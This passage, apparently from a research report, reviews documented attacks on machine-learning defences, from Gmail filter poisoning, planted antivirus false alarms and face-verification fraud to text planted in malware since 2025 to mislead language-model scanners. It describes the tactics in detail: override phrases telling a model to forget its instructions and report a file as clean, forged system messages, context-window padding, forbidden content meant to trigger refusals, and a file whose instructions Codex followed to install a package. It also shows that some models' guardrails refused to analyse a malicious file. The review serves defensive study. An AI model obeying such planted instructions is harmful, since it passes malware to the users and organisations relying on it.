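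Raff and colleagues prefer cheaper defences outside the model, each of which changes a different term in the attacker's inequality. Requiring a credit card before anyone can query the model raises *c*. Retraining the model every few months lowers *k*, because a disguise built against the old version may fail against the new one. Adding rules written by people lowers *p*₁, because the item has to pass them as well. Their advice is for the average company, and they make an exception for products that a motivated attacker can take apart at home. Antivirus software is one such product. They also rate poisoning as unrealistic for the average company, which fits the fourth prediction, but a public mail service that learns from its users' reports is not an average company. Bursztein reports that advanced spam groups regularly tried to skew Gmail's filter through such reports.

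A deeper problem is that *p*, the share of inputs that are attacks, changes as attackers respond to the defence. Suppose that robustness reduces accuracy by 3 points and that all errors are equally harmful. If attacks make up 1% of inputs, the robust model is not worth using, because the largest worthwhile loss of accuracy is 0.95 points. If attackers learn that the ordinary model is easy to fool and attacks rise to 4% of inputs, that limit rises to 3.8 points and the robust model becomes worthwhile. A company that installs it may then see attacks fall almost to nothing, decide that it is giving up 3 points of accuracy to stop a threat that no longer exists, and remove it, after which the attackers come back.

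Raff and colleagues recommend that every operator check a random sample of verdicts by hand, which gives an upper bound on *p*. If 300 randomly chosen items contain no attack, and the reviewers would have recognised one, the operator can be about 95% confident that attacks make up less than 1% of the total. This bound applies only to the defence that was running when the operator drew the sample, but the choice between two defences depends on what *p* would be under each.

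## Incident reports on spam filters, malware classifiers and face verification, to 2024

If attackers weigh costs against returns, most real attacks should take little money or effort, and poisoning should come from groups that can profit from it repeatedly. The best-documented incidents from before 2025 partly test these predictions. They involve Gmail's spam filter, the malware samples that antivirus companies share, and the face check on a Chinese tax platform. The companies have since changed their defences. Researchers also attacked Cylance's malware classifier and Proofpoint's email filter in those years, but these were demonstrations and don't count as incidents.

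### Gmail's spam filter

By 2018, Gmail's defences combined a reputation system, two kinds of classifier and some techniques that Google kept secret. Bursztein describes two attacks on them. In the first, which he dates only to "a few years back", a spammer noticed that when the same attachment appeared several times in an email, Gmail showed the recipient only the last copy. The spammer filled an earlier, invisible copy with the names of reputable domains, presumably so that the filter would count them in the message's favour.

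Spammers have long padded messages with innocent content. Hiding the padding removes the main drawback, which is that a visible disguise can spoil the pitch and lose sales. Once the spammer had found the quirk, they could use it in another million emails at almost no cost. The motive is easy to infer because the message was spam. Bursztein calls it an attempt to evade detection but doesn't say whether the emails got through, so we know only that the spammer tried.

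The second attack was an attempt to poison the data Gmail learns from. Some of the most advanced spam groups regularly reported large amounts of spam as "not spam", and Bursztein counts at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. This mislabeling is good evidence of motive, because hardly anyone except a spammer gains from a filter that lets more spam through. Large, established spam groups should also find poisoning worthwhile.

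Bursztein does not say whether the reports shifted the filter. Repeated attempts within a few months could mean that the first ones worked and the groups came back for more, or that they failed and the groups kept trying. He recommends three safeguards:

- limiting how much any one user can contribute to the training data;
- comparing a new model's verdicts with the old model's on the same traffic;
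- releasing a new model only if it correctly classifies a fixed set of known attacks and normal messages.

If Gmail already had all three measures in place, the campaigns may well have failed, but he recommends the measures without saying they were what stopped the spammers.

As the operator, Google could see the false reports and the accounts that sent them, so its evidence of the attempts is strong. It had less reason to discuss their effects, because a successful attack would embarrass the company and Bursztein advised giving attackers as little feedback as possible, which rules out publicly confirming that a method works. His silence about the effects is therefore only weak evidence about whether the attacks succeeded or failed.

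### False reports against competitors

The evidence for feedback abuse is weaker. The motive is clear in the black-market post on how to "use Google" against a competitor, but the post discusses a method and Bursztein names no victim, so it doesn't establish that anyone tried it. 4chan users did attack CNN's app, apparently out of hostility to CNN rather than competition, but Bursztein does not say how far the app fell in the rankings.

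The motive behind fake popularity is even harder to identify, because likes bought for oneself look much the same to the platform as likes bought to frame someone else. Bursztein therefore warns against assuming that whoever benefits from the fake activity paid for it.

None of his examples traces a false report to a wrongly blocked business. Such victims probably exist, but they are poorly placed to report what happened, because someone who loses an account generally learns about the penalty but not who complained. Only the platform could link the penalty to the complaint, and it would be admitting its own mistake.

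### Mutated ransomware on VirusTotal

VirusTotal shares the files it receives with security companies, so anyone who uploads a file there can send it to many companies' automated systems at once. The antivirus company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family and found that someone had uploaded many samples of it there within a short time. The *Case Studies Page* of the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, which later grew into the attack catalogue MITRE ATLAS, credits the discovery to Christiaan Beek of McAfee's research team.

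The samples contained equivalent text strings, their code was between 74% and 98% similar, and they all had the same compile time, which is when source code is turned into a finished program. Beek's team concluded that someone had run one original file through a tool that rewrites a program's code to produce variants. The shared compile time is consistent with this, since a rewritten copy can keep the original's date. Many of the variants didn't run, but several vendors still labelled them as the ransomware.

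Nobody has publicly identified the person who uploaded the files. PromptRiskDB's *VirusTotal Poisoning* lists the actor as unknown but classes the case as an incident, which assumes a malicious purpose that the evidence does not establish. The same traces would be left by someone trying to fill vendors' data with junk, a student trying out the rewriting tool, or a malware author checking whether rewritten copies still triggered antivirus engines, although a careful malware author would avoid a service that shares every upload with the vendors.

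The *Case Studies Page* nevertheless states that the variants "poisoned the dataset" used by the models that identify this family, and the AI vulnerability database AVID (2023) lists the case under "ingest poisoning". Proving poisoning would require showing that the variants entered a model's training data, that the model learned from them, and that its verdicts on other files changed as a result. The published evidence consists of the vendors' labels on the uploaded files themselves.

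The labels on the variants aren't clearly wrong, because a broken copy of a ransomware program still looks like ransomware, and an ordinary signature could match it without any machine learning. Poisoning is possible but unproven without a test that trains one copy of a model with the variants and another without them, then compares how the two classify files from outside the batch.

The uploads made the threat look larger than it was. A single file and a rewriting tool produced what looked like a surge in ransomware, and an analyst who ranked threats by number of samples would have ranked this one too high. No one is known to have been harmed. McAfee had a commercial interest in being known for spotting such things, and the register's editors chose cases for their impact on working machine-learning systems, which favours the more dramatic reading.

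### False alarms planted in antivirus products

On 7 March 2013, Microsoft's antivirus software began treating a Brother printer installer, an Epson program and a small utility as malware. Jia and Batchelder (2013), who worked at Microsoft and helped investigate the mistake, write in *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation* that it affected hundreds of thousands of customers. The company corrected the detections and released fixes within eight hours.

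The target was the automation that Microsoft used to turn incoming malware samples into detection rules. The day before, someone had sent in hundreds of harmless files containing fragments of the patterns that Microsoft and other vendors used to recognise malware. The attack worked in four steps:

1. The fragments made the files look suspicious, and Microsoft's system treated them as disguised malware.
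2. The system automatically generated a signature for them.
3. It took that signature from the clean part of a file, the part that belonged to ordinary software.
4. The signature then matched the genuine software on customers' computers.

Batchelder and Jia (2013) report in *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks*, the slides of their conference talk, that the attacker submitted about 300 such files to VirusTotal between 6 March and 12 April through Tor, a network that hides a user's location. Microsoft never found any of the files in ordinary circulation. A second campaign, which began on 29 April, almost caused another false alarm by sending about 2,000 junk files that exploited a weak type of signature, which could match two unrelated files. Two of the crafted files reached the August test set of AV-Test, a laboratory that rates antivirus products, because vendors passed samples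 to the testers without checking where they came from.

This case passes all three levels of proof, since there was an attempt, Microsoft's verdict on genuine software changed, and customers had legitimate files quarantined. Microsoft could trace the false alarms to particular crafted files, and the slides list identifying codes for several of them. Microsoft had some reason to blame an attacker for an embarrassing failure, but fragments of several vendors' signatures do not end up in a printer file by chance. Batchelder and Jia do not say that the automation used a trained model, but it derived its rules from incoming data, and corrupting the data corrupted the rules, as in a poisoning attack.

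The attackers' identity and motives are much less certain. Batchelder and Jia label the attacker's goals "assumed". They interpret both campaigns as attempts to find weaknesses, and describe a false alarm aimed at a chosen victim as something for the future. If they are right, the damage in March could have been a by-product of testing.

Reuters' *Ex-Employees Say Antivirus Giant Faked Malware to Damage Rivals*, published on 14 August 2015, reports accusations by two anonymous former employees of Kaspersky Lab, the Moscow antivirus company. They said that for more than ten years, and most intensively from 2009 to 2013, the company had secretly tricked rivals, including Microsoft, AVG and Avast, into flagging harmless files as malicious. According to them, Kaspersky researchers spent weeks or months at a time studying competitors' detection software, then added malicious code to common programs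 and sent the doctored files anonymously to VirusTotal so that rivals would flag the originals as well. They said that Eugene Kaspersky, the company's co-founder, had ordered some of the attacks himself, and that the motives were market share and revenge on companies that copied Kaspersky's detections.

The grievance was real and public. Securelist, Kaspersky's research blog, recounts how a German computer magazine made a clean file and asked Kaspersky to add a false detection for it. Some months after the magazine uploaded the file to VirusTotal, more than 20 scanners flagged it. Kaspersky then ran a similar experiment, and Reuters reports that as many as 14 companies flagged its ten harmless files within a week and a half. Kaspersky Lab (2015) puts the number of files at 20 and stresses that the company did this only once, in 2010, and gave the samples to journalists. These experiments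 show that a false verdict could spread from vendor to vendor and that Kaspersky knew it, but they don't show that the company went on to use the method against anyone.

Kaspersky Lab denied the allegation and said it had been a victim itself. Eugene Kaspersky (2015), in *The abracadabra of anonymous sources*, called the story a mixture of facts and "pure fiction". He wrote that for months his company had received slightly modified copies of files belonging to the gaming platform Steam, the Russian company Mail.ru and the Chinese chat program QQ, and had stored them as malware. In November 2012 the real owners released updates similar enough to the stored files to set off false alarms. At a closed industry meeting in 2013, he added, some participants suspected an antivirus vendor and others thought a powerful malware author might be learning how to avoid detection.

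His account, if true, would not clear the company, because a victim of one campaign can be the author of another. There is some support for the accusation from elsewhere:

- *AVG's experience.* Its former chief technology officer told Reuters, months before the accusation appeared, that waves of doctored samples had arrived about four times a year for four years and ended in early 2013. This matches the period that the former employees gave. But vendors had discussed such attacks among themselves since 2013, so an outsider to the alleged operation could have known the dates.
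- *Emails from 2009.* In a Reuters follow-up printed as The Moscow Times' *Russia's Kaspersky Threatened to 'Rub Out' Rival, E-mail Shows*, Eugene Kaspersky writes of wanting to hit AVG "with their falses" and boasts of having done something similar to a Chinese competitor in 2002 and 2003. The company said the emails "may not be legitimate". Even if they are genuine, they show an intention and a claim of past success, and they don't confirm that anyone attacked AVG.
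- *The Chinese case.* An unnamed Chinese expert, who had worked with both companies, said that Kaspersky faked detections to cause trouble for customers of Jiangmin, a Beijing antivirus company that copied them, and that the campaign brought in customers. Jiangmin's general manager declined to comment.

Reuters found no evidence linking Kaspersky to the printer incident, and Microsoft, AVG and Avast declined to say who was responsible. Batchelder had told his staff not to try to find out. Avast's chief operating officer had earlier suspected malware writers who "wanted to have some fun".

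Boris Sharov, who ran the rival Russian company Dr.Web, told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that it was not clear to him that Kaspersky would have deliberately attacked other companies, and he questioned the story's timing, at a low point in relations between Russia and the United States. As a competitor he had little reason to defend Kaspersky, but he was not neutral. He shared its resentment of companies that copied verdicts without checking them, and Dr.Web had sent testing laboratories slightly modified clean files, with a note that they were clean. Seven products flagged the files almost at once, and about half did within a week.

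Somebody did successfully plant false samples, but the allegation that Kaspersky was behind it is serious and unproven. It comes mainly from anonymous people who may have had a grudge, supported by disputed emails. The method also depended on vendors trusting each other's verdicts. In 2015, security executives told Reuters that vendors had become more careful about this and that such false alarms were much less of a problem.

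### A fake face for the tax office

In face verification, a model checks whether a person is who they claim to be by comparing the picture from their camera with a photo on file. A liveness check may also ask them to nod or blink, so that holding up a printed photo won't work. Fraudsters in Shanghai got past such a system on a government-run tax platform, which used it to check the people behind companies that issued official invoices through the platform.

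South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters* reported in March 2021 that the group bought high-definition photographs and personal details on the black market. They used an app to turn the photos into videos of faces that nodded, blinked and opened their mouths. A modified phone then fed the video to the system in place of the camera's picture. An unnamed suspect explained that the camera never started, and the system accepted that the suspect was in front of it. Passing the check allowed the group's shell company to issue fake tax invoices to paying clients.

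The motive was plainly money. Prosecutors valued the fake invoices at 500 million yuan, about $76 million, but the reported takings were only "millions of yuan". A separate entry in AVID (2023) lists the pair as collecting $77 million, which seems to treat the face value of the invoices as income. Buyers would pay less than face value for a fake invoice. If the takings were 5 million yuan, the fraudsters earned 1% of the face value.

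The equipment was probably cheap, since the *Case Studies Page* describes an attack of the same kind that used low-end phones with modified software, a virtual camera app, and bought photos and identity details. The method was also reusable. The two people prosecutors charged, surnamed Wu and Zhou, had been operating since 2018.

The Hongkou case is the clearest case of harm in the group. The platform accepted people who were not present, which led to false invoices with a large total face value. Shine's *Fraudulent use of people's personal identification in Hongkou* reports that two people were jailed and fined up to 70,000 yuan. The account comes mainly from prosecutors, who wanted to publicise a success and warn people to guard their personal data. But they also had to convince a court, and no other case here was tested that way.

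The court's verdict was narrower than the headlines. 袁 (2021), *虹口检察院通报侵犯公民个人信息犯罪新类型案件* ("Hongkou prosecutors report a new type of personal-information crime"), a short article in Shanghai's *Xinmin Evening News*, does not name the defendants but appears to describe the same case. It reports that they were convicted of infringing citizens' personal information, and that investigators came across the face fraud while pursuing a much larger invoice fraud. The defendants got the invoice sellers past the check, and used the same method to help others pass checks in government, security, payment and shopping apps. If this is the same case, the defendants supplied a service, and the 500 million yuan may be the value of their clients' business, not their own.

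AVID classifies the case as an adversarial example, which fits poorly because the video showed the right face, so the attackers did not need to make the face-matching model confuse one person with another. The liveness check failed because it did not verify that the picture came from the phone's camera. A more accurate face-matching model would also have accepted the video. An attacker who controls the phone can replace the model's input for the price of another phone, and has little reason to pay for a more sophisticated attack.

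Individual losses are harder to attribute to a failure of face verification. Caixin's *The Heated Fight Against Facial Recognition Scams* (2022) reports that a Beijing resident named Li lost 430,000 yuan (about $60,000) within minutes in June 2021, although face verification should have protected the transfer. Li's loss alone does not prove that a fake face deceived the bank, because a fraudster can also persuade a victim by phone to complete the check themselves.

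The weakness persisted after the case. In December 2025, Mitchell (2025), in *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools*, reported on a test by iProov, a company that sells face verification. Its testers used face-swapping tools and virtual camera software to pass an identity check under a false name. This was a demonstration in a test environment, and iProov profits from concern about the problem.

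### Why cases cannot be counted

Case reports can prove that an attack happened and, when there are emails, confessions or a trial, sometimes why it happened. They are a poor guide to how often attacks happen, because they include only attacks that someone noticed and chose to report.

False alarms get noticed because customers call when their printers stop working, but successful evasion is harder to detect. A phishing email that gets past a filter looks legitimate to the filter's owner, and even if a victim complains, the cause may look like an ordinary miss. Public cases therefore probably overrepresent false alarms and failed attempts. This bias also affects the evidence about methods. No attacker described here is known to have used an optimisation algorithm. That fits the prediction that criminals prefer easy methods, but a subtle alteration would also be the hardest to spot.

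After the 2013 attacks, Batchelder and Jia searched three months of Microsoft's records for signs that someone had deliberately caused false alarms in its products in the same way. They found six suspicious events but nothing conclusive, which could mean that such attacks were rare or that deliberate and accidental false alarms look alike in the records.

The existing counts also lack totals to divide them by. The four attempts on Gmail that Bursztein reported cover a few months at one company, with no figure for the false reports that Gmail receives in a normal week. Hongkou's prosecutors handled 50 cases of personal-information crime from 2019 to autumn 2021 and called defeating face verification a new type, but *Xinmin Evening News*'s account does not give the number of cases of that type. Estimating how often attacks occur would require records that also include days without attacks.

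## Incident reports since 2025 on text planted to mislead language models

Most incident reports since 2025 concern language models that check suspicious files or emails. Attackers plant sentences that have no effect when the file runs, hoping the model will act on them. The reports come mainly from security companies that found such text. They are strong evidence of attempts, but none names a commercial product that let a malicious file or email through because of the text. The closest case is a test in which researchers gave a real attacker's file to several well-known models and some refused to analyse it.

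### How planted text reaches the model

Cohen (2026), a researcher at JFrog, a company that checks software packages for malware, describes a typical AI scanner in *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*. The operator tells the model that it is a malware analyst and asks whether a file is dangerous, and the scanner pastes in the file right after the question. Prompt injection is possible because the file reaches the model in the same stream of text as the question.

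Program files suit an attacker especially well. A comment in a script never runs, so the attacker can write anything there without breaking the program. Compiled programs don't keep their comments, but the attacker can just as safely add a text string that the program never uses.

The effect of a refusal depends on the software around the model. An analyst who pastes a file into a chatbot can see that the chatbot refused. An automated scanner has to turn every reply into an action, such as blocking the file, passing it or sending it to a person. If it passes every file the model doesn't call malicious, a refusal or an empty reply lets the file through, just as a clean verdict would.

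### Four ways to spoil an analysis

The simplest approach is to state that the file is harmless or to order the model to report no malware. This works only if the model gives the planted text more weight than the code next to it.

Attackers also try to make the model refuse to analyse the malware. They add text on a forbidden subject, usually nuclear or biological weapons, to trigger a guardrail. Cohen describes a guardrail as a separate safety layer that monitors the model's input and output and replaces the answer with a refusal when either looks dangerous. The user then never gets the analysis, even if the model could have recognised the malware. A guardrail that checks the whole input will react wherever the text is, but attackers still have a reason to put it at the top, because a tool that reads the file in order will then stop before it reaches any code.

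Attackers can also make a model respond as though its session had failed by planting forged status messages in the file it is inspecting. They use this against models that work in several steps, running tools on the file while the surrounding software returns results and status messages. A model that mistakes the forged messages for real ones may stop early or write an incomplete report.

The last approach is padding, which places filler text in front of the malicious code. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and enough filler pushes the code out of that window or past the point where the scanner cuts off a long file. Padding can help the attacker even when the whole file fits, because a few malicious lines are harder to find among many harmless ones.

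Defenders can handle refusals, aborted sessions and overlong files with a rule outside the model that requires further inspection whenever there is no complete verdict. The rule fails when the model accepts a false claim that a file is harmless, because the scanner then returns a complete but wrong verdict.

### FRUITSHELL, Skynet and a fake plugin

FRUITSHELL is a short script for Windows computers that gives an attacker remote control of the command line. Its author disguised the code by naming variables after fruit. A two-line comment at the top, addressed to language models, says they need not analyse the file because it only generates prime numbers, though it contains no code for doing so.

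The script appeared on VirusTotal in January 2025. TechCentral.ie's *AI-based malware makes attacks stealthier and more adaptive* (2025) reports that Google named it that November as one of five malware families with new AI-related features, and that Google's researchers had observed it in real use. Expert Insights' *New AI-Enabled Malware Adapts Its Behavior Mid-Attack* reports that they also described it as publicly available, so anyone could copy the comment.

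Fetterman (2026), in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, a review by the security research group Cisco Talos, reports that the same comment appeared word for word in nine other scripts in the 15 months after that first upload. The scripts came from at least four actors. None was a version of FRUITSHELL, so these actors had copied the comment without the malware. Some of the scripts were simple, while others belonged to an advanced collection that Talos calls ROZESHELL.

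The copying fits the prediction that attackers add tricks that take almost no effort, but it doesn't show that the comment worked. Fetterman doesn't name any product that the comment fooled, though in Talos's own tests the most effective planted texts of this general kind helped the attacker in about 35% of runs.

Check Point's system flagged the 2025 sample Skynet despite its planted text. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) reports that an anonymous user in the Netherlands uploaded the sample to VirusTotal in early June 2025. The planted text, full of spelling mistakes, is a request for the model to forget its instructions, act as a calculator and reply that it has found no malware. Check Point's researchers gave the code to two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, and both continued the analysis.

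Skynet looked unfinished. It collected files from the victim's computer but only printed them to the screen, and it prepared resources that it never used. The researchers thought it might be an isolated component or an experiment. They did not know why the author had included the text, but suggested practical interest, curiosity or a personal statement. Skynet may have been a demonstration with no intended victim, but nobody has established this.

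In the third case from this period, the attempt to mislead a language model was part of a working theft operation. A user called "hamburgerisland" uploaded a package to npm, the main public library of JavaScript code, with a name closely resembling that of a popular plugin for checking code. Koi Security, which found the planted text, reports that the package collected the settings stored on the developer's machine, which often include passwords and access keys, and sent them to the attacker. One version also contained a sentence asking the reader to forget everything it knew and accept that the code was legitimate. The Hacker News (2025) reported 18,988 downloads as of December 2025, when the package was still available. The number of victims is lower, since not every download led to a theft.

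Koi's timeline suggests that the package lasted so long because vulnerability databases and npm didn't follow up on an early detection, rather than because of the sentence. An automated analysis identified an earlier version as malicious in February 2024, but the databases listed only that version, not the later one that contained the sentence. The attacker then published new versions with the same malicious behaviour, and npm removed none of them. Koi says it doesn't know whether the sentence ever fooled a tool, but its own engine looks for attempts to manipulate AI and flagged the package because of it.

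### Which was first

Check Point called Skynet the first attempt of its kind, while Talos says FRUITSHELL was first. The security company StepSecurity still described similar text as novel in June 2026. Check Point and Talos could both be right if Check Point meant the first case to be published and Talos meant the first to exist. Skynet was the first case documented publicly, in June 2025. FRUITSHELL was on VirusTotal five months earlier, but Google did not write about it until November.

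The fake plugin could be older than both, because its first versions date from February 2024 or before. But the planted sentence was in a later version, for which Koi gives no release date. FRUITSHELL is therefore the earliest case with a firm date. StepSecurity's claim is wrong if it refers to text that tells a model to report that a file is clean, because Skynet's author had tried that a year earlier.

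### Proxy scripts and padded emails

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, lets customers run small programs called Workers on its servers and uses language models to help check them for abuse. In early 2026 its threat team saw a surge in scripts, including VPN services, that relay internet traffic through the platform. Cloudflare (2026) reports finding in March that one of these scripts contained thousands of lines of repeated notices to any AI, in several languages, that the code was safe.

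The apparent motive was to run a proxy service on somebody else's servers, much as the people mining cryptocurrency on Google's free tier wanted to use somebody else's computers. The author of such a script gets a working relay if a detector wrongly passes it, and perhaps loses an account if the detector blocks it. The notices probably also took little effort to write, since they were mostly repetition.

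Cloudflare caught the script during routine analysis, when the notices stood out as an anomaly. It doesn't say whether its AI check had passed the script earlier or how long the proxy had been running, although it is one of the few victims that could find out. The case is therefore a clear attempt with an unknown effect. The script's author may also have planted too much misleading text. When Cloudflare made 18,400 test calls to seven models, small amounts of such text tended to lower detection and very large amounts tended to raise it.

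Phishers were trying something similar at about the same time, but their hidden text contained no instructions. IT Brew reported in May 2026 that Sublime Security, an email security company, had found emails containing a large amount of harmless text in a font too small for people to read. One included a sportswear newsletter and another a whole romance novel. The phishers apparently hoped that a model reading the full message would find it mostly innocent.

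Years earlier, a spammer used the same trick on Gmail's filter by hiding the names of reputable domains in an invisible attachment. The romance novel could also mislead a filter that counts words, so the text alone cannot prove that the sender was targeting a language model. Luke Wescott, who works on detection at Sublime, told IT Brew that he had first seen the tactic about three months earlier and had counted a few dozen separate cases in the week of the interview. He said of the results, "We did not see it work".

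### The Shai-Hulud worm

The most damaging campaign to use planted text is a series of attacks on software packages with Shai-Hulud, a worm (self-spreading malware) that steals credentials from software developers. Several versions use those credentials to publish infected copies of the packages the developers maintain, which other developers then install.

*Shai-Hulud Campaign Evolution* (2026), by the security company Zscaler, traces the campaign from September 2025 and finds no text meant to mislead scanners until 8 June 2026. Zscaler links the earlier attacks to a group called TeamPCP with high confidence. On 12 May 2026 the group published the worm's complete source code, and it offered a $1,000 prize on a criminal forum for the biggest attack built from it. After that date, similarities in code no longer identify the attacker.

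The published code may also date the first planted text a few weeks earlier. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) mentions that leaked Shai-Hulud code contained a string meant to stop Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, from analysing it. If SentinelLABS means the code that TeamPCP released in May, the refusal tactic was available to copycats before the June attacks.

Vendors apply the names "Miasma" and "Hades" differently. Zscaler calls the March 2026 attacks Miasma and the May and June attacks Hades, while StepSecurity (2026) uses Miasma for the attacker and Hades for the June campaign. The planted text that several companies analysed was in the June packages on PyPI, the main public library of Python code, many of which were tools for biology and machine learning. Zscaler reports that Socket, which monitors package libraries, found 37 infected files across 19 packages. As the campaign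 spread, SecurityWeek reported at least 29 affected packages, and 471 malicious files across npm and PyPI.

The malicious file in these packages began with a long comment, which the computer skipped. StepSecurity and Socket describe its purpose differently:

- StepSecurity says that the text instructed any model to ignore the disguised code below it, classify the package as verified and clean, and write a safe report.
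- Socket's account, which Schneier (2026), in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis*, quotes at length, describes fake system instructions together with content that breaks AI companies' rules. In its view a poorly built scanner might refuse, become confused or reach a verdict before it got to the malware.

The comment either differed between packages or contained both elements. Tom's Hardware's *New malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts* supports the second possibility because it describes forbidden content combined with a statement that the model is running without safety rules. Combining them would make some sense for an attacker who doesn't know which model will read the file, because a model that obeys would report the file as clean and a model that refuses would give no verdict.

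The planted text did not hide the campaign. Endor Labs' *Shai-Hulud "Hades" Wave Hits Six PyPI Bioinformatics Packages via Stolen Tokens* (2026) reports that attackers published six infected packages in under a minute on 8 June and that the company quarantined all six within 30 minutes. The attackers had uploaded them with a JavaScript tool, an unusual way to publish Python code that can be noticed without a language model. Socket also noted that ordinary pattern rules and behavioural checks still worked.

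The campaign had victims, since the attackers published through stolen accounts and credentials, but no report attributes an infection to the comment misleading a scanner. Package attacks also do most of their damage before many people have examined the packages. In May, a single compromised account released 639 malicious versions of one family of packages within an hour. An attacker working at that speed gains from any delay. If a model's refusal sends a package to a busy analyst, that could help the attacker even if the analyst judges the package correctly, as long as it stays available in the meantime.

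### A real file that made models refuse

Cohen's test is the best evidence that planted text of this kind can change what a model returns. JFrog found that an npm package from the same family of attacks opened with a long block of text resembling classified documents about weapon systems. The text contained no request for a clean verdict, and the attacker seems to have wanted the model to return no verdict.

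JFrog's researchers gave the same file to several models through chatbots, programming interfaces and a coding agent, and on a local computer. Claude refused in every setting. Gemini refused through its programming interface but caught the malware in its chatbot. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local copy of Qwen read the file to the end and reported both the planted text and the disguised code.

In the blocked cases, the researchers could watch the model write its answer. It was already describing the suspicious code, and sometimes the planted text, when the guardrail deleted the analysis and substituted a refusal. Because the attacker had not persuaded the model of anything, Cohen thinks the model's ability matters less than whether a guardrail screens its answer.

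This makes JFrog's evidence stronger than Check Point's test of Skynet, in which the text failed, but it still does not show an effect on a real scanner. Cohen does not describe testing the same file without the opening text, and guardrails against malware might have blocked part of the analysis anyway, although the answers from ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen show that many models will read such a file. JFrog also did not show that any product in use treats a refusal as a pass. The results reflect the settings in June 2026, and AI companies often adjust their guardrails.

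Another npm package tried padding its main file. ESET describes a stock phrase of chatbot agreement repeated tens of thousands of times before the malicious script, apparently to use up the model's context window. Socket, summarising its own research, says that the package also contained prompt injection and comments meant to trigger safety rules, and that it "tests" AI malware scanners. The author may have combined nearly every known tactic to find out which ones work, and could be an attacker or a researcher. Neither summary identifies the author.

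### Fake system failures in macOS.Gaslight

On 22 May 2026 someone uploaded a Mac program to VirusTotal. SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, named it macOS.Gaslight. It gives an attacker remote access and can steal browser data, command histories and the file in which macOS stores passwords. SentinelLABS assesses with high confidence that it belongs to a cluster of activity aligned with North Korea, partly because Apple's detection rules group it with malware the researchers had already tied to that country.

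The program contains 38 fake "system" messages, including claims that an access token has expired, that memory and disk space have run out and that operations keep failing, as well as false warnings about security flaws. The attacker wrapped them in markers that imitate those an analysis tool uses to separate its own instructions from the data it passes to the model. A model that mistakes the messages for real ones might abandon the analysis, cut it short or refuse to continue.

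This took more thought than writing a two-line comment, because the author must have known or guessed how such tools arrange their text, perhaps from the open-source ones. SentinelLABS contrasts the 38 messages with earlier cases, in which the attacker relied on a single block of text.

As of 23 June, no antivirus engine on VirusTotal detected the file. This doesn't show whether the fake messages work, because SentinelLABS is describing static engines, which don't read text as instructions. The researchers don't report testing the messages on a model or finding a product that the messages misled. They also examined the program without running it against a live target, and the sample lacked the settings that an operator would supply. The evidence therefore shows a serious attempt, probably by a state-aligned group, but its effect and any harm it caused are unknown.

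### GuardBreaker in an attack on Ukraine

In September 2026, ESET reported that UAC-0099, a group it describes as aligned with Russia, had used the refusal tactic against a target in Ukraine. The group's Windows script downloads and installs MATCHBOIL, a program that only this group uses and that brings in further malware. One comment in the script asks for help building a nuclear weapon, a trick ESET named GuardBreaker.

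ESET infers that the group was allowing for an AI system in the target's defences. That is plausible, since the group had recently checked victims' computers for other analysis tools, such as the network monitor Wireshark. But it doesn't show that the group knew what this target used. Reports about the same trick in the Hades packages had been public for three months, and the comment took almost no effort to add, so the group would have had enough reason to try it even if it knew nothing about the target's defences.

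ESET does not name any scanner that stopped at the comment. It advises businesses to find out what their AI tools do when they refuse or fail. According to ITmedia's *マルウェアに「核兵器の作り方を教えて」 AIによるコード解析を止めさせる新手口「GuardBreaker」* (2026) (roughly, "'Tell me how to build a nuclear weapon': GuardBreaker, a new trick that stops AI code analysis"), ESET also advises them not to let a single model decide whether code is safe, and to check further when a model gives no answer.

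### Reports from autumn 2026

Talos's October review of 84 samples found three lesser-known malware families in addition to FRUITSHELL. Help Net Security's *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (2026) reports that Talos researchers traced one planted text to a named instructor in red teaming, the practice of attacking an organisation with its permission to test its defences. Within 12 months of its first confirmed use in a real attack, the same text had appeared in unrelated malware. The wording in a criminal's file may therefore be a teacher's example, which makes it harder to separate incidents from demonstrations. Copying such text also lets attackers use it without knowing much about language models.

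Two other reports from October are only partly relevant here. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) draws on an analysis of 35,878 "skills", which are add-ons that teach an AI agent new tasks. In the attacks it describes, the attacker writes instructions for the agent and hides them from whoever checks the skill first.

In the other case, the security company Forever Security found a file in the Downloads folder of a customer's computer containing instructions for OpenAI's coding agent Codex to install a malicious package. Forever's software stopped the installation. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) reports that Codex followed the instructions in more than 90% of Forever's tests, most of which used a harmless substitute for the malware.

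Codex was programming, not judging whether the file was safe, so this was an attack on an AI tool rather than on a learned security tool. The method may still work on security tools. The file was long and read like dull engineering guidelines, which Forever's researchers think helped, because agents refuse a short request to install a package. Skynet's author had opened by telling the model to ignore its previous instructions, a request that any model trained since has probably seen many times.

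### Espionage, theft and free servers

The planted texts vary less than the attackers' motives. UAC-0099 was attacking a target in Ukraine, presumably to spy on it, while the people behind Hades wanted developers' credentials. Both used forbidden content to provoke a refusal. Whoever wrote the Cloudflare scripts wanted free infrastructure and used the same kind of assurance as FRUITSHELL's author. This is probably because copying a sentence takes almost no effort, so the attacker doesn't need to choose the tactic that best suits the target.

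An attacker's motive affects how much harm a failure does to the attacker. A proxy operator whose script Cloudflare blocks can open another account. A credential thief needs the malware to stay in the package library only briefly, and each stolen credential may give access to more packages. A spy has much more to lose from discovery, and a request for nuclear weapon designs in the middle of a script is easy to notice. UAC-0099 may have accepted that risk because it put the comment in an early-stage script whose loss would matter little, though the script also led investigators to a tool that only this group uses.

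macOS.Gaslight is harder to place. The passwords and browser data that it collects would be useful for spying or for stealing money, and SentinelLABS does not say which the operators intended. Its author clearly invested more effort than the people who copied FRUITSHELL's comment, as one would expect of an attacker who values each victim highly. One sample is not enough to establish a pattern.

Planted text can also expose malware because, as Fetterman points out, it has to be in plain text. Koi's engine flagged the fake plugin because of its planted sentence, and the wall of notices made Cloudflare's threat team look more closely. Adding such text may therefore hurt an attacker whose malware would otherwise have escaped detection.

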